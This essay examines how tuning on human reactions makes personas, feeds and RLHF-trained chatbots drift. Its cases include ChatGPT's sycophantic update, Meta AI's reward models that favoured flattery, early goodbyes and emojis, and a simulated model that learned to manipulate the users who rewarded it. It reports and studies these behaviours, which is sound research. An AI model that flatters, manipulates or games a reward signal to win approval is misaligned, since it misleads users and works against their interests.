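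The drifts match less closely for invented detail. Aitana's makers deliberately wrote her a family, and the Zurich researchers told their models they could make up a persona. El and Zou told their models to stick to the facts, so Qwen's added errors are better evidence that selection itself can favor invention. But Llama's posts contained fewer invented numbers after the same training.

Quick reactions often count for more than later judgment. Viewers replayed Emily's clips because they had missed a picture, and people stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing". Goedecke points out that GPT-5 ended so many answers with a teaser for something else it could do that there is a setting to turn this off. The teasers resemble Jessie's hook, although an offer of further help can be useful. Goedecke has no evidence that training on engagement produced them.

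Finally, tuning concentrates on the people who respond most. Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or bonding with the AI. To give the reward model enough examples, they raised the share of hearts in its training data to 10%, so its million examples included 100,000 hearts, about as many as 100 million ordinary messages would produce. Such a model learns much more about people who bond with a chatbot than about those who get an answer and leave. In a more extreme case, Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it.

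### Crowds and single users

The blog post *Outrage for groups, adoration for individuals* (2026) proposes a difference between feeds and chatbots. It suggests that outrage holds a group's attention, but that in a private conversation we avoid people who keep provoking us and prefer those who admire us. The post has no data, and the research on feeds is more mixed. In one experiment, hostile political posts on X drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

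The way people's reactions are counted could produce this difference even if their tastes stayed the same. Suppose 6% of people like an attack on outsiders enough to share it and 94% dislike it, while 3% would share a milder post. In a feed, most of those who dislike the attack scroll past, so it gets twice as many shares as the milder post. In RLHF, each rater has to choose between the two, including those who would have scrolled past in a feed, so the milder text wins 94 to 6.

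That protection weakens if a chatbot can identify the 6%, because it can then give them the attack and everyone else the milder text. Private agreement can also be hostile to someone outside the conversation. When Cheng and colleagues' participants described a quarrel, the sycophantic chatbot sided with them against the absent person.

### What holds a language model back

Most personas have no equivalent of the expert raters who judge many language models' answers. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. An outside rater has less reason to reward agreement with the user's mistakes.

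Meta's experience with its characters supports this caution about users' own clicks. In a small study, Nie and colleagues found several ways in which reward models trained on them went wrong:

- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers say this reproduced ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
- Users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but did react to the final answer, so the reward model favored wordy answers over questions.
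- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different share of positive reactions from others, so the reward model could score the activity instead of the reply.

Meta therefore made trained annotators' rankings the main reward, but it asked them which reply was more engaging. Using trained annotators can remove some errors from the reward signal without changing what the company is trying to increase.

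The effect of written principles also depends on their content and on whether anyone enforces them. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy before the April update, but no required test checked for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that instructions promoting values such as social harmony could slightly increase inappropriate agreement, though they don't claim that all such instructions do. They also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues showing that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

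The penalty for moving far from the starting model slows drift but doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Meta's penalty also uses a moving reference point, a running average of the model's initial and intermediate states. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversations. Any habit that a user and a chatbot have fallen into, including flattery, could spread in this way.

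Personas have some restraints of their own. The Clueless ignores men who flirt with Aitana, and Microsoft limited XiaoIce's sessions. These restraints depend on the operators' scruples, and operators often want the drift, so whether anyone resists it depends on the business as much as on the technology. Sam profited from divisive captions, while OpenAI withdrew a model that users had preferred in tests. Meta falls between the two, counting more engagement with its characters as success but treating sycophancy and excess emojis as faults to correct.

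### The argument from personas to language models

The case for treating personas as a warning about RLHF can be put as follows:

1. Operators of personas and developers who use RLHF both optimize human reactions.
2. Human reactions depart from people's interests in regular ways.
3. Stronger optimization exploits the difference more.
4. Drift in personas therefore predicts drift in language models.

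Persona tuning and AI training on human approval both optimize human reactions, but a follower replaying a clip is doing something very different from a paid rater comparing two explanations. The two kinds of training are most alike when a chatbot's own users supply the reward, as they did for GPT-4o and Meta AI. They are least alike when the reward goes to answers a program can verify, because no human reaction is involved.

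*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect that systems trained to predict behavior will depart from people's interests in regular ways. Fast, emotional responses are more frequent than considered ones and more alike from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. These systems will therefore learn them best, even if nobody intends it. Lerman writes mainly about social media, but a reward model trained on clicks also predicts behavior.

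However, regular departures can go in different directions. Chai's labels and Meta's hearts both came from chatbot users, but they had opposite effects on goodbyes. To use a persona's drift to predict a model's, we need to know which signal each was tuned on.

The claim about stronger optimization conflates two problems. A reward model's predictions of how people will react can be wrong, and people's reactions can be a poor guide to their interests. Version 12 of Meta's characters is an example of the first problem. The reward model trained on real users' traffic scored this version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50 to 65% for successful releases. But a reward model trained on internal traffic scored them higher only 43.7% of the time, and in the live test engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning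 sign.

A company that wants engagement will notice this kind of failure because engagement drops. But if a model gets better at winning reactions that work against people's interests, engagement rises and the test looks like a success. Gao and colleagues' experiments and Meta's version 12 therefore provide good evidence that strong optimization can exploit a reward model's errors, but little evidence about whether it harms people who react as predicted. Evidence of that harm comes from Williams and colleagues' simulation, in which users were manipulated, and from real people who gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to repair a quarrel.

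More pressure doesn't always make things worse, either. Shapira and colleagues showed that training can also reduce agreement, and in the 100-post example, selection sometimes helped the audience. The third premise holds only when the signal rewards something harmful and the system can produce more of it.

### Human intent and the platform's ranking

One objection is that people made the personas drift. Sam knew his captions were divisive and wrote them for money, so his story may be evidence of his motives rather than of optimization. This is a good objection to using Emily Hart as evidence, but it is weaker against the general claim, since nobody at Meta wanted a chatbot that kept saying goodbye. However, the Meta case is already evidence about a language model, so once we have it, Emily's story adds little support to a prediction about language models. Her story is still useful because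 it shows what a real audience will reward when someone is willing to supply it.

Another objection is that a platform's ranking affects which posts a persona's audience sees. In the MusicLab experiment, which Lerman describes, people chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by how often others had downloaded them. Early popularity made a song more visible and so more popular. The winners varied widely between identical settings, and a song's quality didn't reliably predict its success. An operator who copies last week's most successful post may therefore be copying one that succeeded partly by luck.

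A ranked feed affects which posts people see and can react to, whereas an RLHF rater sees both answers in a comparison. Drift in a feed is therefore a poor guide to what raters will prefer. The companion chatbots are better evidence because no feed determined whether a user saw Chai's next message or Jessie's farewell. But Chai didn't report what its selected replies said, and Jessie's farewells came from researchers rather than from training.

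The known cases are also a skewed sample, because reporters write about personas that become offensive or absurd, not about those whose audiences made them slightly funnier. These cases can show which drifts are possible, but not how often tuning on approval produces them. The argument therefore supports only the prediction that a model is likely to drift in the same direction as a persona if users reward the same behavior with the same kind of signal and nothing else in the training opposes it.

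### Writers who draw or reject the parallel

In June 2025, less than two months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called social media feeds "an example of misaligned AI" in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that they understand people's short-term preferences but exploit something in the brain that overrides long-term ones. His description also fits ChatGPT's flattery fairly well, though he did not mention it.

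Goedecke calls sycophancy a "dark pattern", a term for interfaces that trick people into doing things they would rather not do, and compares it to an endless feed of short videos. When readers objected that AI companies had not intended it, he replied that a dark pattern can be accidental. A broken "unsubscribe" button traps a customer even if nobody broke it on purpose. He also thinks the sycophancy is largely deliberate, because companies want high scores in public comparisons and users who return.

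Schneier (2026) says in *AI Chatbots and Trust* that chatbots are sycophantic only because of companies' design decisions. Tests of models at different stages of training count against this, since models trained only to predict text already defer to users' mistakes. But companies choose whether to reduce that tendency or reward it, and some recent models show very little of it. Companies can therefore still be responsible for sycophancy, as Schneier argues, even though he is wrong about its origin.

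In May 2025, Lambert rejected the idea that OpenAI was farming engagement. He attributed the April update to an error in training and testing, and reported that the people who train models' behavior at leading laboratories weren't thinking about retention at all. The New York Times later reported that daily return visits had counted in the update's favor and that OpenAI then set a target for daily users. Both accounts could be right about different people, since researchers may be trying to improve a model's personality while managers choose among versions by retention.

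Others argue that chatbots and feeds have opposite effects. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the Financial Times columnist Burn-Murdoch compared chatbots' influence with tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and social beliefs. He found that all the popular chatbots he tested nudged people away from extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) called his analysis "at best, questionable", and a commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dismissed the comparison as one between unlike things.

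In *Pro-social media*, Matthews suggests that Burn-Murdoch might be right because a language model behaves much the same for everyone until someone gives it context, whereas a feed is tailored to each user. Matthews quotes the philosopher Dan Williams: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it." In Matthews' example, people on X asked Grok about a video of an immigration agent fatally shooting a driver. Grok's answer that the driver had not been trying to run the agent over displeased many conservatives.

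Matthews admits that sycophancy is his biggest reservation, though he suspects it leads to delusions only for a minority of users after long conversations. The profile experiment suggests that a single paragraph about the user is enough to produce a milder form of sycophancy. As chatbots remember more about their users, they will become less like the central source he describes and more like a personal feed.

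In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, William Brady, whose research on outrage and likes appeared earlier, and the psychologist Eli Finkel reply to the Financial Times. They point out that the chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories had been designed to challenge them. That doesn't answer Burn-Murdoch's result, which came from ordinary chatbots. Their main argument is that advertising rewards whatever keeps people coming back. They say this business model is what matters, even if a chatbot isn't a social network. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within six weeks its ad revenue passed an annualized $100 million.

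Brady and Finkel's case about advertising is more a forecast than a finding. ChatGPT was already sycophantic in 2025, before it carried ads, so advertising can't have caused that sycophancy. Their case would be stronger if the versions OpenAI released after adding ads were more flattering than the earlier ones.

### Feed remedies tried on language models

Platforms have long tried to weight reactions by what they predict about the future. *GenRec* (2026) describes how Netflix does this with a language model that ranks its recommendations. Separate reward models estimate how strongly each kind of short-term engagement goes with long-term outcomes, such as returning to the service or exploring more of the catalog. Each training example then gets a weight that determines how much the model learns from it. Netflix chose this method because it is simple, stable and efficient. But the model only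 chooses among existing titles, so unlike a chatbot, it can't invent a new way to raise its score.

To choose which reaction to reward on Meta AI, Han and colleagues compared users' reactions on their first day with whether they were still active in the second week. A 10-point rise in the share of hearts went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Partly for this reason they chose hearts, and the model trained on them learned to say goodbye too early. People who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and return, so getting more hearts from users doesn't necessarily make them like it more. Hearts may therefore stop predicting long-term use once a model is trained to get them.

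After finding faults in users' clicks, Nie and colleagues gave those clicks less influence. They used predicted thumbs-up and continued chats only as extra scores when selecting replies for fine-tuning, not as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Three more versions with rising engagement followed this restriction and the cap on win rates. That is evidence that the restrictions didn't reduce Meta's engagement much, but engagement doesn't measure whether the characters flattered people less.

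Delayed ratings have produced the most encouraging result. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that ordinary RLHF collects judgments before people know how an answer worked out, and proposes gathering them over time. *RLHS* (2025) tested hindsight simulation, a shortcut that trains a model on feedback that accounts for simulated consequences. In a human study, participants rated their satisfaction immediately and again after learning more about the outcome.

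Ordinary RLHF scored marginally higher at first, averaging 3.74, but satisfaction dropped significantly once people knew the outcome. The model trained with hindsight then scored higher, at 3.71, and left fewer people with regrets. An A/B test that stopped at the first rating would have led to choosing the wrong model. However, the method works best where someone can predict the consequences. The effect of a year of flattering conversations on a friendship is harder to simulate, and a company that instead waits to ask users will hear mainly from those who stayed.

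Warning labels, which platforms use widely, look less promising. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites a study by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues in which labels changed how people perceived sycophantic AI but not how much it influenced them.
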